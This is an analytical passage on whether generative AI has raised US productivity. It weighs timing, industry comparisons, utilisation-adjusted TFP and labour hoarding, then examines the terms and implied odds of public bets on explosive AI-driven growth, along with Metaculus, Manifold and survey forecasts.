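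The mechanism is plausible, but it makes the present figures harder to use as evidence. Slow growth fits the first phase and fast growth fits the second, so almost any figure is compatible with a large effect of AI. A test would need a separate measure of what firms spend on training and reorganisation.

Brynjolfsson's suggestion that the United States had reached the second phase by 2025 is also doubtful. The share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, according to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish article about research at regional Federal Reserve banks. Firms that were only beginning to use generative AI should have been holding measured productivity down rather than raising it.

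### Did the pickup come at the right time?

If AI caused growth to speed up, the acceleration should have followed the spread of the technology. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. The timing better fits the unusually high rates at which Americans had been changing jobs and starting businesses since the pandemic. He concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause, though it may be contributing now.

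Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far and that the recent pickup "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, most of them yet to come. Their analysis dates mostly from June 2026 and doesn't include the November figures, but those barely change these findings.

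Timing can rule out AI as the cause of the initial rise in growth, but not as part of the reason growth has stayed higher. The amount people use AI puts a rough limit on its contribution. Workers used AI in just under 6% of working hours, according to the San Francisco Fed analysis described by Realtid. An extra 0.7 points of growth a year for four years comes to 2.8%, so AI would have had to make those hours almost 50% more productive to account for all of it. The best-known workplace study, of customer-support agents, found a gain of about 15%. At that rate the total gain would be 0.9%, or 0.3 points a year over the three years from ChatGPT's release to late 2025.

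The San Francisco Fed's own estimate of AI's contribution is 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. On these numbers, AI could account for roughly half of the current speed-up in growth, but such calculations assume that gains in one task carry over to the whole economy, which may not happen. If AI halves the time for a task that takes up a tenth of someone's week, it saves 5% of the week. The firm produces more only if the person uses that time well and nothing else holds up the work.

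Surveys suggest that many firms have not got that far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the executives believed.

### Did heavy users of AI gain more?

If AI were raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. This has been checked in three comparisons of American industries.

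| Study | Measure of AI | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | Share of firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment | Change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth, from 2007–19 to 2019–25 | Positive link, but chance could explain it |
| CSIS | Six measures, one built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude | Slowdown in hours after 2022, and rise in productivity growth to 2024 | No link |
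| Soto and colleagues | High, medium or low exposure to AI | Productivity in each group over time | Exposed sectors grow faster, but trends have barely changed |

Syverson's result depends heavily on retail, where few firms use AI but productivity sped up a lot. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance, though he admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is statistically risky. Half of his later period also came before ChatGPT, so even a strong correlation would show only that the sectors now using AI did well after 2019, without showing that AI was the reason.

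Information, finance and professional services have both high exposure to AI and fast productivity growth, but if they also grew faster than other sectors before AI was widely used, the difference is not evidence of an AI effect. A gap between exposed and other sectors that widened over time would be evidence, but Soto and colleagues do not find a clear widening.

The CSIS result is the most negative, but its data also end the earliest, because detailed industry figures stop in 2024. It is good evidence that AI was not having large effects on whole industries by then. It cannot exclude smaller effects, or effects in 2025 and 2026, when far more people were using AI.

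The same comparison between countries would be harder, and none of these studies attempts it. Growth in 2026 differed between countries mainly because of oil and hardware exports. AI would therefore have appeared to reduce output in a Gulf state that used it everywhere, and to raise output in Taiwan even if nobody there used it.

### Better technology or busier workers?

Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more machines or work their staff harder. Economists try to remove both effects by calculating total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use the people and equipment they already have:

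g_A = g_Y − α·g_K − (1 − α)·g_L − g_U

Here g_A is adjusted TFP growth, g_Y is output growth, g_K and g_L are growth in capital and labour, α is capital's share of income, and g_U is the change in utilisation. If output grows by 2.5%, labour is unchanged, capital grows by 3%, capital's share of income is 0.4, and utilisation rises by 1%, then adjusted TFP grows by 2.5 − 1.2 − 0 − 1, or 0.3%.

The San Francisco Fed publishes such a series for the United States. CSIS reports that it grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. On this measure, better technology added almost nothing to firms' output over that period.

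This is the clearest negative result of the tests, but it covers one year of a volatile series. Utilisation is also hard to observe, so economists infer it from signs such as the length of the working week. The adjustment removes one real effect of AI along with the noise, because if a firm's staff produce more thanks to servers it bought to run AI, the formula counts part of the gain as extra capital, not better technology. Syverson, whose measure does not adjust for utilisation, finds that TFP has followed the same faster path as output per hour.

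### Rival explanations

CSIS's own explanation is labour hoarding. In 2020 and 2021 many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to return. When they later let the surplus go, or stopped replacing people who left, output per hour rose without any new technology. CSIS finds that growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had hoarded the most labour. When it put hoarding and each AI measure into the same regression, hoarding still predicted the slowdown and no AI measure did.

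The regression explains hours better than it explains productivity. Labour hoarding should lower output per hour while it lasts and restore it when it ends, leaving no gain over the whole period. But the official growth figure of 2.2% a year is measured from the end of 2019, before the hoarding began. By the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was nearly 5% higher than if it had kept growing at the old rate of 1.5% a year. The end of hoarding can make growth since 2022 look fast, because output per hour was low at the start of that period, but it doesn't seem able to explain a level so far above the old trend.

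Changes in who is working may explain some of the rest. The Economist's article cites tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Average productivity then rises even if nobody produces more. A sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect. Neither the article nor CSIS quantifies these changes, and no study described here tests all the rival causes together.

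Pay has also lagged behind output, as one would expect if machines were replacing workers. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune, and real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year. But labour's share was drifting down long before generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

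In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its forecasts for the first time, before it was clear whether AI had affected the figures. Official forecasters had been slow to recognise the boom of the 1990s. CSIS calculates that if the part of the acceleration that came from slower growth in hours reverses completely, the US government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than the CBO's forecasts imply.

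## How have public bets on fast growth been written?

Several economists and AI researchers have bet money on whether growth will speed up. Two bets from 2023 are on whether world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak by 2043, and one from August 2026 is on whether US output per person rises at least 15% above its earlier peak by the end of 2033. All three have odds of 4:1 against fast growth. Those odds are a poor guide to what either side believes, and none of the bets depends on whether AI caused the growth.

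### Barnett's bets on world output

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who thinks AI could greatly speed up growth, made bets with Ted Sanders and with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, gives the terms of both. Barnett beats Sanders if, by 1 January 2043, either of these exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in any single year:

- real GWP
- world primary energy consumption, which counts the energy in coal, oil, sunlight and other sources before anyone turns it into electricity or petrol

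If Barnett wins, Sanders pays him the current market value of $4,000 worth of VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, bought at the closing price on 1 July 2023. If neither condition is met, Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 worth. (That day was a Saturday, so they will need Friday's price.)

Caplan's bet has the same deadline and the same test of GWP, but no energy clause. If he loses, he would pay Barnett the current value of an S&P 500 holding that was worth $2,000 at the close on 27 July 2023. If he wins, Barnett would pay him the current value of a holding worth $500 at that close. The bet is cancelled if either of them dies before it is settled.

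Caplan expects resource shortages, technical problems and above all politics to hold growth back. He asks how GWP could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. But his bet is against a rise of 30%, not 100%. If countries that produce half of world output did not grow, the other half would have to grow by 200% to double the total, but by only 60% to raise it by 30%. His argument about permits is therefore much stronger against a doubling than against the 30% rise in his bet.

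Caplan's terms also don't name a data source. Barnett opened a prediction market on the same 30% test. Its rules, as copied in Mantic's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, accept figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution. Any one of them is enough, so the market resolves on the highest estimate. The rules also count every year before 2043. The bet with Caplan is less clear about a jump in output in 2042, because the first full-year figures would appear only after the deadline.

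World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, so neither bet is close to paying out early. In September 2025, 43 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024). The energy clause probably adds little to Barnett's chances against Sanders. In October 2025, Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) showed a median date of January 2055 for world output to pass that level, and August 2073 for energy use to do the same.

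### A bet that ignores official figures

Caplan made a later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who expects AI to have dramatic effects but doesn't know whether they will be good or bad. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real GWP was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both amounts rise with consumer prices.

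Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, so this bet can detect a long, moderate acceleration that the 30% test would miss. It also needs no peak rule, because a rebound can't take output to four times an earlier level.

The bettors agreed to judge GWP "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan would count things that AI systems built in space, even if no country's accounts included them. This covers some of what GDP misses, but it means that no published number can settle the bet. Caplan himself is the judge, with three named substitutes if he dies or becomes incapacitated. The word "plausibly" helps Karnofsky, since Caplan only has to think that output might have quadrupled.

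### The 2026 bet on the United States

The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the largest of these bets in a post on X on 14 August 2026, and five people had agreed on terms by 16 August. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. The stakes total $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

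The bettors use the BEA's series for quarterly real GDP per person. If y is output per person and Q is any quarter up to the last of 2033, the fast-growth side wins if:

y in quarter Q ≥ 1.15 × (the highest y in any quarter up to Q − 4)

Q − 4 is the same quarter a year earlier. Using the peak means that a rebound from a recession is not enough to win the bet. In the second quarter of 2021, for example, US output per person was about 12% higher than a year earlier, but less than 2% above its level at the end of 2019.

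Because the search for the peak stops at Q − 4, growth has a year to build up. If the peak could be as recent as the previous quarter, output would have to rise by 15% in three months, an annualised rate of 75%. Even an economy growing steadily and very fast by normal standards would almost never pass.

Quarterly data also make the test easier to pass than annual data would with the same threshold. Suppose output per person is flat until mid-2030, grows by 3.6% a quarter for four quarters, and is then flat again. It ends 15.2% above its old peak, which wins the bet. But its average for 2031 is only 11.2% higher than its average for 2030, because the growth is split between two calendar years.

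The population figure counts humans only. Without this rule, a change in official definitions could decide the bet. The United States has about 340 million people, so adding 51 million AI systems to the population would cancel a 15% rise in output per person.

### Close calls and revisions

The BEA normally publishes three estimates of a quarter's GDP before its annual revisions. If any release puts GDP more than 15.5% above the peak, the fast-growth side wins immediately. If a release puts it between 14.5% and 15.5% above the peak, the bettors wait for that quarter's third estimate, and the fast-growth side wins if that figure is at least 15%. Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet.

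A margin of half a point looks wide enough for ordinary revisions. On 25 November 2026, the BEA raised its estimate of annualised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). That is a large revision to a growth rate, but it raised the estimated level of output by only about 0.2%. Revisions might be larger in an economy growing fast enough to win the bet.

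The settlement rules slightly favour the fast-growth side. It can win on any release before the deadline, including an annual revision that raises an earlier quarter's figure above 15.5%, and it keeps the win if a later revision lowers that figure. The other side can win only after the BEA first publishes an estimate for the last quarter of 2033, expected in early 2034. For that quarter the rules favour the other side, because a first estimate of 14.3% would make the fast-growth side lose immediately, even if the third estimate would have been 15.1%.

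This hypothetical example shows how the clauses work together. Output per person peaks at 100 in the last quarter of 2029, falls to 88 by the second quarter of 2030, and then recovers to 90, 94 and 99 over the next three quarters.

| Quarter | First estimate of output per person | Growth on a year earlier | Highest level up to Q − 4 | Growth from that level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2031 | 103.0 | 17.0% | 100 | 3.0% | None |
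| Q3 2031 | 107.0 | 18.9% | 100 | 7.0% | None |
| Q4 2031 | 111.0 | 18.1% | 100 | 11.0% | None |
| Q1 2032 | 114.8 | 16.0% | 100 | 14.8% | Wait for third estimate |
| Q2 2032 | 119.8 | 16.3% | 103 | 16.3% | Fast-growth side wins |

A test of year-on-year growth would have paid out in the second quarter of 2031, when output was only 3% above its old peak. If the third estimate for the first quarter of 2032 is 14.6% above that peak, which is too low, the bet stays open. The first estimate for the next quarter, 16.3% above the peak, then settles it more than a year before the deadline. The winners would keep their money even if the BEA later cut that figure to 14.9%.

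In the first quarter of 2032, the base is more than two years old. So after a slump, the peak rule can count growth over more than one year, even though the contract describes the condition as growth "within a single year". This makes little difference with a 15% threshold, because two years of ordinary American growth raise output per person by only about 4%.

If the BEA abandons the series, or the bettors dispute the result, a neutral arbiter will decide. The bettors have not yet chosen one, which is the weakest part of the contract, because each side will know the disputed figures by the time they have to agree on an arbiter. The BEA might also not publish a third estimate, as happened for the third quarter of 2025, when it published only two after that autumn's government shutdown. A new reference year for prices would not affect the bet, because growth rates in a chained series don't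 depend on that year.

### The productivity bet

Erik Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon, an economist who expects slow growth to continue, has a far lower threshold. The bet is posted on Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers, and *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* gives its terms. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private US business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth averaged 1.1% in the 2010s. The stakes are $400, and Brynjolfsson told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that he thinks of it as "more of a reputational bet".

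Brynjolfsson is ahead, with growth averaging 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 in the November 2026 figures from The Tribune. Treating the decade as the ten years from the end of 2019, the growth he still needs over the remaining three and a quarter years is:

(1.018¹⁰ / 1.022^6.75)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 1.0% a year

He would win narrowly even if growth returned to the 1.1% of the 2010s. If growth averages 1.5% a year, as it did from 2007 to 2019, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 1.5 points, he has about a 75% chance of winning. In August 2026, forecasters in Metaculus' *Long Bets series* put his chance at 66%, but only 14 people had made forecasts.

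Revisions to the data could still affect the bet. In January 2026 the average since the end of 2019 was 2.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Growth of 2.1% over the following year could not have raised it to 2.2%, so most of the increase must have come from revisions to earlier figures. If later revisions returned the average to 2.0%, Brynjolfsson would need growth of about 1.4% a year from here to win.

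### What 4:1 odds mean

Suppose a bettor stakes $1 on fast growth to win $4, and gives fast growth a probability of p. The expected gain is:

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

This is zero when p is 20%, the break-even probability. For any stakes, the break-even probability is the fast-growth side's stake divided by the two stakes combined.

| Bet | Staked on the fast-growth side | Staked against | Break-even probability |
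|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | $1,000 in shares | $4,000 in shares | 20% |
| Barnett and Caplan | $500 in shares | $2,000 in shares | 20% |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | $1,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

For Karnofsky's bet, the probability covers a collapse in output as well as fast growth.

The 2026 contract lists 20% as the "implied probability" of fast growth. This is the break-even probability, above which the fast-growth side gains on average and below which the other side does, so it need not be anyone's estimate. The bet would make sense to both sides if the fast-growth side put the probability at 25% and the other at 15%, and equally if they put it at 80% and 1%.

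The repeated 20% also looks more like a convention than a forecast. Barnett has two ways to beat Sanders and only one to beat Caplan, yet he got the same odds from both. The 2026 bet has those odds too, although it concerns a different economy, a lower threshold and a deadline nine years earlier. Ho supplied five-sixths of the money against fast growth in that bet, so its odds are weak evidence of what economists in general think. However, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a blog post by an outside observer who would side with Moll, describes the disagreement as genuine.

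An extra dollar may also be worth less to a winner in a much richer world. Let v be the value of a dollar after fast growth, compared with its value without fast growth. The break-even condition becomes 4pv = 1 − p, so:

p = 1/(1 + 4v)

If incomes double and a dollar is worth half as much to the winner, v is 0.5 and the break-even probability rises to 33%. The loser also pays in dollars that matter less to him, so someone who gave fast growth a 30% chance could sensibly bet against it. If AI instead took the winner's job, money might be worth twice as much to him, and the break-even probability would fall to 11%.

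MacAskill's position is different because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. He cares about how much good $40,000 could do after growth had taken off, which might be very little if governments and companies had already made the important decisions about AI.

The winner may also not be paid. The 2026 bettors have put no money in escrow and rely on one another's honour. If the fast-growth side thought it had only a 50% chance of collecting its winnings, because of a catastrophe or a refusal to pay, it would need to believe fast growth was at least 33% likely for the bet to be worthwhile. A bettor who fully intended to pay would still expect to hand over the full amount after losing, so this risk discourages bets on fast growth more than bets against it.

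People also turn down bets they think are good. In the comments on *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, one forecaster suggested a bet of $12,000 against $4,000 on world energy use rising by more than 25% in a single year before 2035. Thomas Kwa, who had put the chance above the break-even level of 25%, agreed that the bet favoured him but said he wasn't the best person to take it. He was more willing to consider smaller amounts and a 2045 deadline. When stakes are small, people can also accept slightly bad odds for the publicity or the fun of the argument.

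### Shares or consumer prices

Caplan chose shares as the stake because $2,000 would be "a trivial sum" in 2043 if Barnett were right. If fast growth made the shares worth three times what they would otherwise have been, Barnett's winnings would also triple. If a dollar were then worth a third as much to him, the two effects would cancel and the break-even probability would again be 20%.

Paying in shares only works if share prices keep up with output. Competition might pass most of the gains from AI to consumers, or the most valuable companies might stay out of the S&P 500. Barnett would then be right about growth but collect very little. Shares have a practical advantage, though, because Sanders could have bought $4,000 worth of VOO in 2023 and been certain to have enough to pay.

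The 2026 bettors instead adjust all payments for US consumer prices from August 2026. This protects a winner from inflation, but $40,000 worth of goods matters less to people when the average income is $900,000 than when it is $90,000. The problem is probably smaller for a deadline in 2033 than for one in 2043. The bet also settles as soon as output is 15% above its previous peak, when people may not yet be much richer, though a winner who saves the money will spend it in a later economy that may be.

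Linking the stake to consumer prices suits Karnofsky's bet better than linking it to shares would. He also wins if world output halves, and a stake in shares might then be nearly worthless when he collected it.

### How each bet could go wrong

None of the conditions mentions AI, so growth from another cause would count. AI-driven growth could still fail to meet them if it were too slow, came too late or happened outside the places the bet covers.

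| Bet | Fast-growth side wins without AI | Fast-growth side loses despite AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | A new energy source raises world energy use by more than 30% in a year | AI raises world growth to 20% a year for five years, with energy use growing no faster |
| Barnett and Caplan | World output stays below its peak for more than eight years, then returns to trend within one | AI raises world growth to 20% a year for five years |
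| Karnofsky and Caplan | A nuclear war halves world output | AI raises growth to 6% a year for 20 years, which multiplies output by only 3.2 |
| The 2026 bet | The United States mobilises for a war as it did in 1942 | AI raises growth in output per person to 10% a year for five years, a total rise of 61% |
| Brynjolfsson and Gordon | Changes made during the pandemic keep productivity high | Firms spend the late 2020s reorganising around AI, and the gains arrive in the 2030s |

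The 2026 bet could also miss a real acceleration if American AI developers assigned their models, in their accounts, to subsidiaries in a country like Ireland. The bet is a poor guide to world output, since American growth of 15% would leave world growth at only about 5% or 6%.

The bets don't test whether AI caused the growth, but high thresholds partly make up for this. Very little apart from AI could plausibly raise world output 30% above its peak in a year. A major war could push one country past a 15% threshold, but the bettors would easily recognise a war. Brynjolfsson's 1.8% threshold is too low to rule out other causes in this way. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), even Gordon accepted that the pandemic would raise productivity a little by speeding up digitisation.

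Brynjolfsson could also win because of older AI. Daniel Rock, his co-author on the J-curve, expects him to win but thinks generative AI is still too new to show in national productivity figures. Rock thinks AI has probably already affected those figures through the machine learning of the 2010s.

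## What probabilities do markets and forecasters give to fast growth?

The private bets break even at a probability of about 20%, and public forecasts fall on both sides of that. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a year of 30% world growth before 2043 at about 15%, while traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put it at 45%. Economists expect much slower growth. In a survey that ended in February 2026, the median economist forecast US growth of 3.3% a year for 2025–29 even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

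### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers, who earn points rather than money for accuracy. For questions about a date or a growth rate, the site publishes a median and two quartiles, with a quarter of the probability below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one.

Four questions from 2020 directly concern explosive growth. Metaculus asks when world real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) concerns growth of 30% or more in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) set a deadline of 2050 for a four-year doubling like the one in Christiano's test. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* concerns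 the highest annual growth rate this century.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median or probability | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year above 130% of the earlier peak | October 2025 | 114 | January 2055 | December 2035, 2123 |
| 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | October 2025 | 174 | 58% | – |
| Output doubles within four years, before 2050 | October 2025 | 92 | 43% | – |
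| Fastest growth in any year this century | August 2026 | 52 | 11.3% | 7.2%, 28.9% |

The two forecasts have moved in opposite directions. In autumn 2024, the page for Matthew_Barnett's human-level AI question showed a 34% chance of a four-year doubling of world output and a median date of March 2051 for the first year of 30% growth. By October 2025, the doubling had become more likely, but the median date for 30% growth had moved almost four years later. Any news that made one more likely should have done the same for the other.

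The 58% is also the middle of a wide range of individual forecasts. In about December 2024, when the figure was 59%, Metaculus reported that the quartiles of those forecasts were 25% and 75%.

Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* had a median forecast of 4.4% in June 2026. Its 36 forecasters gave a 25% chance of growth above 6.0%, a rate the world has exceeded in only three years since 1960. The same page showed a 12% chance that US growth would set a record before 2030. The rules of that question, as copied in *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high before 2030?*, put the old record at 8.7%, in 1950. US growth was about twice that in the war years 1941 to 1943, so the question concerns a post-war record.

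### Prices on Manifold

Manifold's traders buy contracts with mana, a play currency. At a price of 45%, 45 mana buys a contract that pays 100 mana if the event happens. Barnett's market on 30% growth before 2043 is one of a series with the same rules and different deadlines. The prices below come from the pages for 2027, 2035 and 2043, and the 2043 page also shows the price for 2040.

| 30% growth before | Price | Date |
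|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | July 2025 |
| 2035 | 25% | May 2025 |
| 2040 | 36% | July 2025 |
| 2043 | 45% | July 2025 |

From 2027 on, these prices imply a 3% to 5% chance each year of the first year with 30% growth, so they are at least consistent with one another. But they are based on very little trading. The 2043 market apparently had 30 traders and 1,303 mana of trades, not much more than the 1,000 mana that Manifold gives each new user.

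### Testing the forecasts against each other

Several of these forecasts imply a chance of a 30% year before 2043, and they differ widely.

| Forecast | Date | Chance of a 30% year before 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, whether Caplan wins his bet | September 2025 | 15% |
| Metaculus, first year above 130% of the peak | October 2025 | about 34% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 45% |
| Metaculus, fastest year of the century | August 2026 | below 25%, even by 2100 |

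(The 34% is an interpolation between a 25% chance by December 2035 and a 50% chance by January 2055.)

The forecasts on two Metaculus questions conflict the most. Forecasters on one gave a 50% chance of a year with 30% growth by 2055, while those on the other gave less than a 25% chance of such a year this century. The peak rule can't explain the difference, because it can only make the event in the first question less likely.

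The forecast for human-level AI doesn't fit well with these growth forecasts either. If a year of 30% growth has less than a 25% chance of happening this century, and a 58% chance of happening within 15 years of human-level AI, then human-level AI can have at most a 43% chance of arriving by about 2085. Yet Metaculus showed a median date of May 2042 for transformative AI, which means a 50% chance by then. Human-level and transformative AI may be defined differently, but probably not differently enough to explain the gap.

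Metaculus forecasts also imply that a moderate acceleration is unlikely. In June 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) was December 2052. If output doubled in four years and grew by 3% a year in the other six, growth would average 9.1% over the decade, so a decade averaging above 6% should be much more likely than a four-year doubling. But the forecasts give a 50% chance of such a decade by the end of 2052 and a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. If both forecasts are right, world growth is very unlikely to average around 7% for a decade without a burst of much faster growth.

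Manifold's probabilities look strangest for extreme growth. In April 2025, *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* gave a 3% chance of a year of growth that fast before 2027. Three months later, Manifold gave the same chance of 30% growth by that deadline, although 10,000% growth would multiply output by 101 in a year. For 2035, the probabilities were 14% for 10,000% growth and 25% for 30% growth. Taken literally, these imply that a boom that passed 30% would have a better-than-even chance of also passing 10,000%.

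### Why the gaps persist

The forecasts are unstable because few people contribute to them. On Metaculus, the upper quartile for the fastest year fell from 76% in February 2025, with 46 forecasters, to 29% eighteen months later, with 52, while the median hardly changed. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) concerns growth after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its median fell from 9.4% in June 2025 to 6.0% a year later, with only three more forecasters.

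Long horizons discourage traders from correcting even large errors. Suppose the market price implies a 45% chance of 30% growth before 2043, but a trader thinks the chance is 15%. A contract against it costs 55 mana and, by the trader's estimate, has an 85% chance of paying 100, so the expected gain is 55%. That is about 2.5% a year over the seventeen and a half years to the deadline. The trader could gain sooner by selling the contract, but only if others changed their minds and the 45% price fell.

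The same arithmetic explains why the market still gave a 3% chance to an event that was almost impossible. In July 2025, a bet of 97 mana against 30% growth before 2027 was almost sure to pay back 100, but that was a return of only about 2% a year, in a currency with no cash value. Metaculus forecasters have even less to gain from predicting the century's fastest year of growth, since that question is due to resolve in January 2101.

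Another problem with bets on catastrophe is that winners may never collect. A commenter on the 2043 market wrote that 30% growth "would be the end of humankind". As with the private bets, this risk discourages people from betting on fast growth. That pushes prices below what traders believe, so it can't explain why Manifold's price is so high. The price may be high because people who expect fast growth are the most likely to trade on it, and with so few traders, their views strongly affect the price.

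Betting real money would help, mainly with short-term forecasts. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, lists contracts on US GDP growth in the current quarter. These pay out within months, but they give no information about growth in the 2040s.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Surveys can get careful answers by paying people for their time. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts could earn $100 an hour.

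Respondents forecast US growth, first with everything considered and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

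The researchers stressed that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or slow adoption could delay its use. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

| Median forecast of US growth per year | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
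|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Forecasts for the moderate scenario fell between the overall forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. Economists' median forecasts for growth in output per hour by 2050 were 2.0% under slow progress, 3.0% under moderate progress and 4.0% under rapid progress.

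Economists expect much better AI without much faster growth. Their most common reason was that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. They also cited an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* adds that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected scientific breakthroughs. Some of them wondered whether US GDP would still be a meaningful measure if, for instance, production moved into space.

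No group's median forecast is near 10% growth, but a forecast with a low median can still include a substantial chance of extreme growth. The economists' combined forecast for the rapid scenario in 2050 gives a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4%. For AI experts, the 90th percentile is at 10%, the cap that the researchers placed on growth rates in these combined forecasts. Because of the cap, the combined forecasts don't distinguish a small chance of 12% growth from a small chance of 30%.

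The five-year average also makes the forecasts to 2030 look lower than the growth they imply for 2026–29. The survey began in October 2025, when most of that year was over, and the economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. An average of 3.3% for 2025–29 therefore requires an average of about 3.6% over the other four years. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, and those who chose to spend eight hours on it may not be typical.

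### Where the disagreement comes from

Published estimates cover a much wider range. The 14 on Cunningham's list have AI adding between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth, though 12 are below 3 points and the median of all 14 is about 0.7. They are only roughly comparable, since some refer to GDP, some to labour productivity and some to TFP. The two highest are also total growth rates, not additions to growth. For example, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated growth of about 18% a year if AI automated all work within 20 years.

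Prominent people in the AI industry give growth figures at the upper end of the range. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Karger and colleagues' results suggest that such views are not typical of the field, since the overall median among their AI experts was 3.0% for the late 2040s. But that group is small, and half of its members work in policy.

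Cunningham argues that economists and AI insiders disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. The lowest estimate on his list, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, shows what he means. Acemoglu assumes that AI could help with 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Each automated task saves 27% of its labour cost, and labour is a little over half of total cost:

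0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

That figure is the total productivity gain over ten years. Someone who expected much better AI would put larger numbers into the formula, but even if firms automated every task, it would give a gain of only about 15%, or 1.4% a year. Predicting explosive growth requires the further assumption that AI labour becomes very cheap and keeps multiplying, which is partly a claim about economics.

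Unlike Cunningham, Karger and colleagues find that economists disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. A quarter of economists give the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter give it 20% or more. But the median growth forecast for the late 2040s is only about 1.2 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so moving from 6.7% to 20% should raise an economist's overall forecast by 0.15 points. By contrast, the typical economist's 80% range for growth within the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7%.

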